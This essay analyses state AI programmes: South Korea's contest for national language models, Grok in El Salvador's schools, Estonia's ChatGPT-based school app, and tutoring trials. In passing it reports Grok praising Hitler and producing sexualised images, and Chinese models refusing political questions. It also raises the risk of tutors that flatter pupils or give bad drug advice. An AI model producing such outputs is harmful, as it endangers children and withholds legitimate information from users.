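In June 2025 South Korea's government launched a contest to find companies that could build large language models without relying on foreign ones. Koreans can still use ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, but the science ministry decides which companies get public help, and on 15 December 2026 it is due to offer everyone free assistants that run on Korean models. The main argument for the plan is digital sovereignty, which supports some parts of it much better than others.

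### What the state gives and what counts as independent

*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted Korean models to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones. It also wanted to reduce the country's technological, cultural, economic and security dependence on global models, according to MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance* (2026). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud (whose parent runs Korea's main search engine), NC AI (an offshoot of a games company) and the startup Upstage.

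The teams get training data and the use of GPUs, the chips used to train models. For the second half of 2026, the ministry raised its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000. The cost is about 40 billion won ($30 million) a team for six months, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, an interview with officials.

In return, each team has to build an "independent" model. Digital Today quotes the project notice, which asks for a Korean model whose makers did everything from design to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Retraining a finished foreign model doesn't count. The ministry spelled this out as three conditions:

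- The team trains the model from newly initialised weights, even if it uses open-source code.
- Koreans can develop and run the model in any situation, with no restrictive licence or outside control.
- The team respects open-source licences and discloses the work it built on.

### The first round and the borrowed encoders

The ministry has scored two rounds so far, each out of 100.

| | January 2026 | August 2026 |
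|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 points: 20 for 13 international tests, 10 for tests against each team's chosen foreign rival, 10 for a state agency's tests | 40 points: 25 for an outside index, 15 for the state agency's tests |
| Experts | 35 points, from 10 outside specialists | 35 points, from 10 outside specialists |
| Users | 25 points, from 49 AI professionals | 25 points: 15 from 49 heads of AI startups, 10 from 185 members of the public |

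LG won the first round with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. On 15 January the ministry dropped NC AI, the only team outside the top four. It had planned to drop just one team, but it also dropped Naver Cloud for failing the independence test.

Critics had accused several teams of copying after the teams presented their models in December. Naver had used ready-made open-source encoders, including one from Alibaba's Qwen, to turn images and sound into numbers that a language model can process. The licences allowed this, but Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model still had to reset the weights and retrain them on its own data, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

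The ministry's rule makes sense as a test of skill. A team that borrows an encoder has not shown that it could make one. It makes less sense as a test of dependence, because Alibaba can't take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. The notice was also not very specific. "Everything from model design to pre-training" could include an encoder, but a company could easily think it meant only the language model. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the evaluation did not take Naver's explanation into account. Teams had ten days to object, and Naver accepted the decision.

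The ministry then reopened the contest to fill the empty place, and even the two teams it had just dropped could apply. Naver declined, and Motif Technologies, a startup, won the place. Changing the rules partway through brought more complaints about fairness.

### Why the team with the best benchmark score lost

On 18 August the ministry dropped Motif, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. It withheld the teams' individual scores until Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. Kim (2026) gives the full scores in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

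| | Outside index (25) | State agency's tests (15) | Experts (35) | Startup heads (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Without the users' points, Upstage would have had 51.8, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. The public's ten points alone did not change the result, as Ryu said, because Motif would still have come last without them.

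Motif therefore had good reason to ask whether the testers knew which company had made each model. If they did, LG and SK Telecom benefited from being household names. The startup heads also judged websites that the teams had built with their models, so a good model could lose points for a clumsy website. Motif's complaint about the weighting is weaker. According to Kim, the ministry settled the criteria with the four teams beforehand and nobody objected.

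The public panel gave ordinary Koreans a small say. About 1,400 people applied, and the ministry drew 200 at random, with quotas for age and sex. But the panelists rated only finished products. The ministry didn't ask them whether the country needed a national model or what it should be good at.

### The distance from the leading models

The outside index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines many benchmarks into one score. Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Motif, a small company, ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

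The three surviving teams were much further behind. Upstage's score is less than 80 per cent of Motif's, so none of the three can have come close to 95 per cent of the best model's score. An index score is a crude measure of ability, but the ministry chose this one. Ryu said the gap to the best models had narrowed since the first round. By October, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon was describing a lower goal of bringing the Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world.

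The ministry still intends to finish the contest. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027 instead of by the end of 2026, as first planned. Each finalist is to get 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. But in March the government will start a separate project to build a model that can compete at the frontier, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. That is nearly 40 times what the ministry expects the third round's chips to cost.

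Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of the project's budget would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and the rest would buy training data. The state would take shares so that the public gets part of any profit, and companies would have to match its investment. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that anyone will use the national models if the frontier project succeeds. Bae replies that many industries need something cheaper, faster or more specialised than the largest model.

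### Free assistants for the public

The models will reach citizens through a service called AI for All. Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, reports that the ministry picked SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants to operate it. SK Telecom and KT are telecoms companies, and Kakao runs the country's main messaging app. Each operator has to offer its own model and other companies' models. At the applicants' request, the ministry did not publish their scores.

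Motif's model lost the contest but will still reach the public as part of SK Telecom's and KT's services. Naver did not take part. It already offers free AI services and was reportedly worried about the tight schedule and low returns.

The target is at least 10 million monthly users (박, 2026, *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*), about a fifth of the population. SK Telecom's assistant will answer phone calls and texts, which should help older people who don't use apps. It is also meant to issue 83 kinds of official certificate and give health information based on people's check-ups and prescriptions (안 and 정, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수*).

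The service will start with chatbots, and agents that act for the user will follow in 2027. *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) reports that a state agency was still discussing privacy and safety measures with the operators less than three weeks before the launch.

### The argument from dependence

Digital sovereignty in AI would mean controlling the chips, data centres, training data, models and apps that a country's people depend on, and no country controls all of them. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by researchers who worked on Freedom House's yearly report on internet freedom, points out that companies in Taiwan make 90 per cent of advanced chips. South Korea's contest uses American-designed chips.

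The argument for a national model goes like this:

1. People increasingly get their information from AI models.
2. Whoever controls a model can withdraw it or change its answers.
3. If the supplier is foreign, its users have no vote over the government that can give it orders.
4. So a people that depends on a foreign supplier can be overruled, about what it may find out, by people who don't answer to it.
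5. A state may protect its people from this, including by favouring a domestic supplier.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best reason to worry even if the foreign government behaves well. He argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree. The argument also fits Scharpf's output test, because a user who switches from one American chatbot to another is still exposed to interference by the same government.

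The danger was mostly hypothetical until the US shut down two Claude models in June 2026. The shutdown showed that the second and third premises are not paranoid, even in an allied country such as South Korea. But a Korean company with a second supplier would have lost little, and for most tasks a rival American model would have been a better substitute than any model in the Korean contest.

### Building, buying and borrowing

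The shutdown therefore shows that a country needs an alternative, but not that it has to train one itself. *Buy versus Build an LLM* describes several ways for a government to get a model, some of which leave a foreign supplier with much more power than others.

| How the state gets the model | What a foreign supplier can still do |
|---|---|
| Pay to send questions to the supplier's servers | Cut off access, change the model, see the questions |
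| Run a private copy under licence | Refuse to renew the licence or sell newer versions |
| Retrain an open-weight model | Stop publishing newer versions |
| Train a model from scratch | Refuse to sell the chips |

Training a model from scratch gives a government the most control but costs by far the most. The guide calls retraining an open model far more cost-efficient, and the government still controls the retrained weights. The guide's writers include people who worked on national models in Singapore and Switzerland, so they have no obvious reason to understate the case for building a model. Korea's independence rule excludes retraining an open model, despite the lower cost.

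The best defence of the rule is that foreign companies may stop publishing strong open-weight models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting access to China's, and a country whose engineers have only ever retrained other people's models would not then know how to build its own. Paying a few teams to learn the whole process guards against this. That is a good reason to fund the contest, but a weaker reason to steer 10 million people towards the resulting assistants, because the country can keep this ability in reserve without people using the assistants every day.

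### Dependence on a domestic company

A Korean who relies on SK Telecom's assistant still relies on a company that can change its answers. In one respect she is more exposed than she would be with a foreign chatbot, which doesn't normally have her prescriptions. The free service could also end. The state has promised to pay part of the operators' costs from 2027, and 최 and 윤 note that the operators will have to find a way to keep the service free once that support stops.

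The usual reply is that Koreans can control a Korean company. They elect the parliament that writes its rules, and their courts and privacy regulator can reach it easily. On Pettit's view this is the difference that matters, since power over people is acceptable when they can check it. But then the benefit comes from the checks, not the company's nationality. The state could write these checks into the deal, for example by requiring operators to give notice before changing their models and to offer users a simple way to move their data elsewhere. Having three operators and leaving foreign chatbots available also help. A ban on foreign models would undo much of this by making Koreans dependent on a few domestic companies.

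### When the favoured companies advise the state

The other standard objection is that companies the state favours end up steering the state. Several facts about the Korean contest fit this worry. The ministry and the competing teams agree on how each round will be scored. Ryu said he switched to the much larger frontier project partly because the competing companies had told him it was necessary. Bae ran LG AI Research until he became minister in 2025.

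The same companies also bid for a state-funded cybersecurity model, with Naver Cloud and LG's companies competing against SK Telecom and Upstage (최, 2026, *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*). Naver's side won (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*). Naver Cloud, which had failed the independence test in January, was therefore leading another national project by September.

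There is also evidence against capture. The ministry eliminated Naver, one of the country's most powerful technology companies, and admitted a little-known startup. It published scores that embarrassed LG. A small country has few companies that can train large models, so the same names will come up under any honest process. Companies that have tried to compete also know what it takes. I have found no public evidence that Bae influenced LG's scores.

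The outside index is probably the best safeguard in the scoring, since neither the ministry nor the companies control it. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes Lee Seung-hyun, an academic who wants to limit the index's weight to 20 or 30 per cent so that the national budget isn't spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. He has a point about Korean language and industry, which a global index measures badly. But LG came first on the January benchmarks and last on the index in August, and without an outside measure the public would not have known how differently the teams ranked internationally.

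The frontier project creates a new conflict of interest. If the state owns shares in a model developer, it earns more when citizens use that developer's products, which it also has to regulate.

France has gone further in backing a single company. On television in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron urged people to download the assistant made by Mistral, a Paris startup, instead of ChatGPT, and the state investment bank owns shares in Mistral. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Mistral had lobbied against such rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had a stake in the company. The final Act included binding rules anyway.

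In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI to public offices. *Buy versus Build an LLM* classes this as a hybrid of building and buying, with the system in European data centres under a board of European nationals. The partnership shows how a national champion can give governments a capable supplier under European law without the cost of training a model themselves.

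Switzerland avoided picking a company by having two public universities and the national supercomputing centre build a model, Apertus. They released it in September 2025 with its training data and code. No shareholder profits when people use it, and anyone can run it or check what went into it. This deals with both objections better than the Korean contest or the French partnership. However, Apertus is well behind the leading commercial models in quality, and most people will choose the better assistant if they can.

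### National models and national censorship

Governments that censor can also argue that they need their own AI to avoid depending on foreign systems. Just Security reports that Russia and Belarus planned a joint AI built on "fundamental and traditional values", and that Iran announced a platform designed to work even if the country were cut off from the global internet. Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, has a model trained to understand Thai culture. According to the article, such restrictions are likely to carry over into national models. The clearest evidence for this is Pan and Xu's study, in which Chinese models refused far more political questions than American ones.

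The argument doesn't justify these projects, because its fourth premise is about a people being overruled by those who don't answer to it. An unelected government overrules its own citizens in the same way when it decides what a national model may say. Foreign models may be the only ones that provide those citizens with information about what their government has done, so depending on a foreign supplier can be safer for them than depending on a domestic one.

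South Korea is a democracy with a free press, and its citizens can compare a Korean answer with a foreign one in seconds, so the risk there is smaller but not zero. People can go to prison under the National Security Act for praising North Korea, which gives a Korean company a reason to make its model cautious on a subject where Koreans disagree about policy. The state agency's tests also include a category for "social safety", and model makers will learn to satisfy whatever it rewards. The ministry could check for such caution before it picks the finalists in February. It could give the models matched political requests about Seoul and a foreign capital, as Liu and colleagues did with Chinese models, and publish the refusal rates.

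## One company's assistant for every pupil or citizen

South Korea's free service will let people choose among three operators and several models, but some governments have settled on one main supplier for a whole school system. El Salvador has agreed to put Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in its public schools, and Estonia gives its upper secondary pupils an app built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Neither country forbids other products, so defenders can argue that nobody is forced to use a free product and that offering one needs little justification, but this argument is much weaker for children who have to be at school than for adults.

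### Grok in El Salvador's schools

President Nayib Bukele announced the agreement on 11 December 2025, according to Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025). xAI (2025) promised to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools within two years, as a tutor that follows the curriculum and adapts to each of over a million pupils. The company and the government would develop the system together and generate datasets and methods for use in other countries.

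xAI mentioned no tender, no vote in the legislature and no consultation of teachers or parents. Bukele does have a strong electoral mandate. He won about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024, though he could stand only because judges chosen by his allies had reinterpreted the constitution's ban on consecutive terms. The election also came 22 months before the deal, so voters had no chance to consider it.

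The government may have paid nothing for Grok. Martínez (2026), in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*, quotes Jen Kha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that the schools got it free. A free system appeals to a poor country, but it also gives officials an excuse to skip competitive bidding, since no rival can offer a lower price.

In September 2026 El Salvador's legislature approved a government bill on buying AI. Alegria (2026) reports in *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* that officials may now award contracts for "national projects" in AI directly to a company, under certain conditions. The national AI agency decides which projects qualify, and it can include some already under way. If the agency includes Grok, the law will retroactively approve a choice the legislature never made.

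The partners had also yet to establish their planned frameworks for governance, auditing and safety, according to Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*. Bukele called his country a "testbed for innovation". People in a medical trial have to consent first, but the announcement contained nothing about whether a family could refuse.

Parents had some reason to worry. In July 2025 Grok had praised Hitler in public posts on X, and within weeks of the deal people were using it to make sexualised images of women and children. A school tutor can have much stricter filters than the public chatbot, but parents can't know whether this one does until somebody publishes an audit.

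Grok is one part of a larger school reform in El Salvador. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the reform began with ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI. The reform now uses Grok and tools from two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026).

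The World Bank (2026) is lending $501 million for the wider programme, which covers grades 2 to 11. It releases the money as the country improves learning, uses technology more effectively and strengthens its institutions. This is a sensible way to lend, but it gives the ministry a reason not to make refusal too easy.

### Scores close to Germany's

In September 2026 Bukele announced that pupils in 171 pilot schools had done about as well in reading, maths and science as the average German or Swedish pupil did in 2022 on PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The pilot schools had taken a related test, PISA for Schools, in June, according to Minero (2026), *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*.

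The result would be astonishing if it were typical of El Salvador, but the country's national scores in PISA 2025 were only 346 in maths, 366 in reading and 385 in science. (El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) swaps the maths and science scores, but the gains it reports since 2022 fit only the order given here.) Germany scored 475 in maths in 2022, so pilot schools at that level were roughly 130 points above the national score.

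Bukele gave one reason for the gap. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports that the government did not pick the schools at random. It chose schools that had the buildings, the internet connection and a community willing to try the new model, and Bukele accepted that this affects the results. Only 1,198 pupils took the test, about seven per school, so how each school picked its pupils also matters. The World Bank also warned that the scores describe the pilot schools, not the whole system.

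Even if the schools did improve, Grok may not be the reason. When the pupils sat the test, the pilot had been running for a little over a year, but xAI's agreement was only six months old. Teachers in the pilot schools also came to work more often, and Bukele acknowledged that the data can't separate the effect of the tutors from that of attendance, training or motivation (El Salvador in English, 2026). Better teacher attendance alone might explain much of any improvement.

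The government has already extended the programme to more than 1,000 schools and plans to reach every public school within 18 months. It could still find out whether the tutors work by choosing at random which of the remaining schools get them next and comparing their scores with those of the schools still waiting. This would cost almost nothing extra, since the government can't reach thousands of schools at once anyway.

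### Estonia's AI Leap

A foundation runs Estonia's programme, AI Leap. According to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative*, the programme came from the president's digital advisory board, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise. AI Leap's *For whom and when* describes negotiations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and tests of ChatGPT and Gemini in the summer of 2025. That is more competition than El Salvador announced, though a negotiation is harder for outsiders to check than a tender with published criteria.

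Teachers went first, with free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025 and groups in each school to work out how to use them. By March 2026, 71 per cent had activated their accounts, up from 59 per cent in December, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*.

The pupils' app was due in September 2025, but the foundation postponed it by a few months because Estonia had no rules yet for protecting minors' data in such a tool. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported at the time that the law did not allow the app. The missing legal basis stopped the launch, as it should have, so it would be harsh to hold the delay against the programme.

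The education ministry, Estonian university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu to make the app, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The foundation also assesses the ethical and data protection risks and plans how to reduce them, according to its chief executive, Visak (2026). It is hard to decide who may read a pupil's chats. If nobody at school can, pupils are safer from state prying, but an adult is less likely to notice when a conversation goes badly wrong. Schools also have to manage parents' rights to access pupil data, which the Estonian Human Development Report's *Estonia’s education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (2026) lists as part of data protection.

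The app also behaves differently from the public ChatGPT. When a pupil asks about the chemical properties of metals, it responds with a question, such as what she already knows about the topic. Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, described this to a committee of the Irish parliament, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. She also told the committee that schools join voluntarily.

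Many pupils have declined. Visak gives these figures for May 2026:

| | Pupils | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a signed contract | 130 | 154 |
| People invited | 19,674 | 5,174 |
| Accounts opened | 12,417 | 3,895 |
| Users that month | 5,705 | 2,113 |

That month, 29 per cent of the invited pupils used the app. The programme missed its targets of 80 per cent opening accounts and 60 per cent of those using them each month. One likely reason is that pupils already had programs they preferred. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* quotes the head of technology at one Estonian school as saying that most pupils want to use the programs they already use.

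These figures do not measure learning. The University of Tartu and Stanford are studying more than 9,000 pupils, but OpenAI is a partner in the study, so the company is helping to evaluate its own product. The Institute of the Estonian Language has begun to compare how well language models handle Estonian, Estonian culture and safety. This comparison may be more useful to the ministry when it next chooses a supplier, because it covers competing models. The programme is expanding to vocational schools.

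### Offers to a whole population

In May 2025 many news sites reported that the United Arab Emirates would give every resident ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not said so. It had announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi and said that the Emirates would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", a vague phrase that reporters took to mean free subscriptions. That November the Emirates made a smaller deal with Microsoft for AI tools and training for more than 200,000 students and educators. Singer (2026) describes this deal and an agreement to supply ChatGPT Edu to 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan.

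Malta has come closer to a national offer. In May 2026 its government and OpenAI announced a free year of ChatGPT Plus for people who complete a course on AI. Adults have to sign up, take the course and claim the subscription, so they are unlikely to get it by accident. After the year, they have to pay or go back to the free version. The scheme resembles a long free trial recommended by the government, and OpenAI gains if people get used to the paid product. That is a reason to ask how Malta chose the company, but it doesn't make the offer coercive.

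### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 bear on whether pupils benefit from such tools. Google DeepMind reported one in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Oreopoulos and Low reported a Tennessee trial in *One Click Away*, and Liu and colleagues reported one at a US university in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*.

| Where | What students got | Result |
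|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without one |
| Classes of 30 instructors at a US university | Access to an AI tutor built into the course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations, comparing sections of the same course |

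A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and is more than a year's typical progress in Sierra Leone. A loss of 0.37 would move a student from the middle to about the 36th. The trials differed in age group, country, product and method, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that what teachers do with a tutor matters a great deal. In Sierra Leone, teachers led its use. The Tennessee pupils could use the tutor on their own but seldom did, like many pupils in Estonia.

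The Sierra Leone result is the best evidence for the Salvadoran plan, since it also comes from a poor country with a shortage of good teaching. But the stronger pupils gained most, which doesn't fit well with a promise to lift every child, and Google was testing its own product. The gap between the Salvadoran pilot schools and their country is about 1.3 standard deviations, five times the gain in Sierra Leone, so the tutors are even less likely to explain most of it.

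None of the three trials tested Grok or Estonia's app, or compared one company's assistant with another's, so a minister can't use them to defend the choice of supplier. Maths scores don't measure a model's moral and political slant, or whether pupils get into the habit of letting the machine do the thinking. A few weeks of test scores also can't settle a dispute about what happens to children over years. Brookings' *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), a summary of a year-long study, concludes that on the present course the risks of generative AI to students outweigh its benefits, but that it is not too late to change this.

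### The argument that an offer coerces nobody

A government that has no good evidence of benefit can still defend its offer as follows:

1. The assistant costs the user nothing.
2. Anyone may decline it.
3. Every rival product stays legal.
4. So the offer adds an option and takes none away.
5. A state that only adds options coerces nobody, and needs little justification.

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers in his essay *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, refusing a threat leaves someone worse off than she would have been in the normal course of events, and refusing an offer doesn't. If a Maltese adult ignores the subscription, her life goes on as before, so the state has made her an offer in Nozick's sense. As with any public spending, the state must still treat suppliers fairly and get value for money, but those are modest demands.

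Nozick's version also shows how an offer can turn into a threat. Suppose a school gives pupils an AI tutor and then cuts the hours in which a teacher answers questions after class. A pupil who refuses the tutor now gets less help than if the school had never introduced it. She is also worse off if teachers set homework that assumes everyone uses it. The argument therefore depends on what happens to people who say no, which we can't learn from the price or from whether rivals are legal.

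### Refusing at school

Compulsory schooling puts the second premise in doubt. The law requires a pupil to be in the classroom, where a teacher decides what the class does. If her school uses Grok, she can't take that lesson at another school instead. To refuse, she has to ask to be treated differently in front of her teacher and classmates, which is hard for most 14-year-olds.

The US Supreme Court recognised this kind of pressure in *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), when it ruled that a public school could not have a rabbi say prayers at a graduation ceremony, even though attendance was voluntary. The majority thought that a teenager who objected would feel pressure to stand with the others, and that she should not have to miss her own graduation to avoid it. The case was about religion, which the US Constitution treats specially, but the psychological pressure is the same.

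A right to refuse can also apply to particular lessons. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a Maryland school district had to let religious parents withdraw their children from lessons with storybooks about gay and transgender characters while their lawsuit continued. A similar right to refuse an AI tutor would be easy to honour if the tutor were an extra, but much harder if it were used in every subject, because the school would have to teach the child another way all day. A ministry therefore has to plan for refusal before it builds the tutor into its lessons.

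Children are also a problem for the argument because it relies on the user's own choice. Estonia's pupils are mostly 16 or older and can probably make a sensible decision about a chatbot. The Salvadoran programme starts in grade 2, with children of about eight, so their parents have to decide for them. Those parents need to know what the tutor records. Siibak and Männiste (2026), writing in the Estonian parliament's journal, point out that pupils already do much of their class and homework on commercial platforms, which collect data on their activity. A chatbot collects more, since a child may tell it things she wouldn't write in an exercise book. xAI plans to produce datasets from the project, so Salvadoran families may be giving up data in exchange for a free product.

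A defender could give up the claim that nobody is coerced and argue instead that schools are supposed to choose for children. States pick textbooks without asking each family, and few people think this is wrong. This argument is better because it doesn't depend on pupils choosing freely. But it also holds the state to a higher standard, because a state that may impose a curriculum owes pupils a fair and balanced one. When Danish parents objected to compulsory sex education, the European Court of Human Rights allowed the lessons in 1976, on condition that the state conveyed the material in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner". Estonia is bound by this principle, and its ministry can't follow it for an AI tutor without testing what the tutor tells pupils.

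### The pull of a free default

The third premise is true in both countries, but a legal rival may not be a real alternative, because people tend to keep whatever product is already in front of them. An antitrust trial in Washington revealed that in 2021 Google paid other companies $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers, though anyone could switch to another in a minute. Google wouldn't have paid that much if defaults had little effect. A school system can make a supplier's product the default for a generation of users, and Musk presented the Salvadoran deal in those terms.

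In Estonia, by contrast, seven in ten invited pupils did not use the free app in May. A default is weaker when people already have a habit, and most Estonian teenagers had used other chatbots before the state offered them one. The default is probably stronger in a Salvadoran village where a school tablet is the only computer a child can use. The state's offer might determine which assistant that child uses for years, while having little effect on Estonian pupils' choices.

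The Estonian app also has an unusually good justification under Scharpf's output test, which requires a policy to address a problem people can't solve for themselves. Pupils can get a chatbot without the state's help, but they are unlikely to choose one that refuses to give the answer, especially if their classmates are using one that does. If the whole class used the slower tool, no pupil would be at a disadvantage. But this is an argument for requiring the app, or for changing homework and exams so that answers from ordinary chatbots are no use. As long as the app is optional, the pupils who most need it are likely to be the first to choose something else.

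A state can reduce the influence of a default assistant and still offer one. Estonia's teachers have two companies' assistants, and its pupils could have two as well. A ministry can also let pupils take their saved work to another product when they leave school, and hold a new competition for the contract every few years.

### Whose speech is a library shelf?

Public libraries are probably the closest precedent for such offers. A library lends books free, nobody has to borrow them, and bookshops stay open. Americans have still gone to court over which books libraries stock, mostly when officials removed some.

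In 1976 the Island Trees school board on Long Island ordered nine books out of its school libraries after some of its members obtained a list of objectionable titles from a conservative parents' group. The books included Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*. Steven Pico and four other pupils sued. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), five Supreme Court justices let the case go to trial, but they did not agree on a reason. Justice Brennan wrote for a plurality that a board may remove a book because it is vulgar or educationally unsuitable, but not because it dislikes the ideas in it. He stressed that pupils use a library voluntarily, and said that boards have far more freedom over what is taught in class.

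In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), readers in a Texas county sued over 17 books that officials had removed from the public library, including a history of the Ku Klux Klan for teenagers and humorous picture books about flatulence. The full federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled against them by ten votes to seven. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote for the majority that people have no constitutional right to receive particular books from a public library, and that anyone who wants a book can buy it or borrow it elsewhere. Seven of the ten judges in the majority also called a library's choice of books government speech, which the First Amendment doesn't restrict. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, so the ruling binds only those three states. In a 2024 case about Iowa's schools, another federal appeals court had refused to treat library books as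 government speech.

The majority's point about bookshops repeats the argument from free offers, and it is reasonable for an adult and a single book. The seven judges' view of government speech is harder to apply to a chatbot. A government can be held to what it says itself. If Grok's answers to pupils were the Salvadoran state's own speech, Bukele's government would be responsible for all of them, including any that praised Hitler, and no ministry would accept that. If the answers are xAI's speech, the state has given one private speaker a privileged place in every classroom, and it needs a better reason than its own right to speak.

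On a middle view, the state speaks only through its selection, as the editor of an anthology does. This view fits libraries reasonably well, because a librarian can read a book, or reviews of it, before buying it. An AI assistant's answers change with each user's question, so a state that selects one has much less of a claim to have chosen what it says. Estonia has a better claim than El Salvador, because Estonia's ministry and university researchers shaped how the app answers.

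### Removing an assistant and never choosing it

Brennan's opinion covered only the removal of books, not their purchase. Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, saw no sense in the distinction, since a pupil can't read *Black Boy* in the library whether the board removed it or never bought it. Rehnquist was right about the effect on the reader. But a library lacks nearly every book in existence, usually because of limited money or space, so a book's absence is very weak evidence of officials' motives. Removing a book that the library has already paid for takes a decision that somebody can be asked to explain.

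The distinction between choosing and removing is weaker for AI. A library that buys one book can still buy its rivals, but a school system that adopts one assistant excludes all the others, so the original choice deserves much the same scrutiny as a removal. A ministry should have to show that it didn't choose a supplier because of how the model treats the government.

A ministry also has more legitimate reasons to remove a chatbot than a book. The text of *Black Boy* stays the same after a library buys it, but a supplier can change a model so that it flatters pupils or gives bad advice about drugs. The ministry must be able to switch off such a model the same day. A rule that made chatbots as hard to remove as books would protect the supplier and leave pupils exposed to harm. Brennan's test of motive allows quick removal, since it lets officials act on accuracy, safety or suitability for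 the age group and forbids them only to suppress ideas. The test would work best if the ministry recorded its reason on the day of removal and published it soon afterwards.

Officials can also remove ideas without removing the product. If a government asked its supplier to stop the school tutor from discussing prison conditions, the tutor would look the same to every pupil. The Island Trees pupils knew which nine books their school board had removed, but Estonian or Salvadoran pupils could find out about such a change only if the state published the tutor's standing instructions and every later change to them.

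## A proposal to judge government models by citizens' panels

South Korea's ministry let 185 members of the public rate finished AI products, which is more say than most governments give citizens when choosing a model. In July 2026 Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, and Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, proposed giving citizens a larger say. Officials would compare how a model reasons about hard cases with how a panel of the citizens it would serve reasons about the same cases. Frazier and Reddie call the degree of match public reasoning fidelity. Their test differs from the federal neutrality principles, which concern whether a model takes sides.

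### How a panel would score a model

Congress would set up a Commission on Public AI Use inside CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tested DeepSeek's models. For each field, such as policing or the courts, the process would run as follows:

1. A committee of specialists and members of the public writes hypothetical cases and keeps them sealed. It also prepares a file for each case, with the facts and the competing arguments.
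2. The commission draws a panel by lot, in proportions that mirror the population concerned.
3. The panel reads the files, decides the cases and gives its reasons.
4. The competing models get the same files and do the same.
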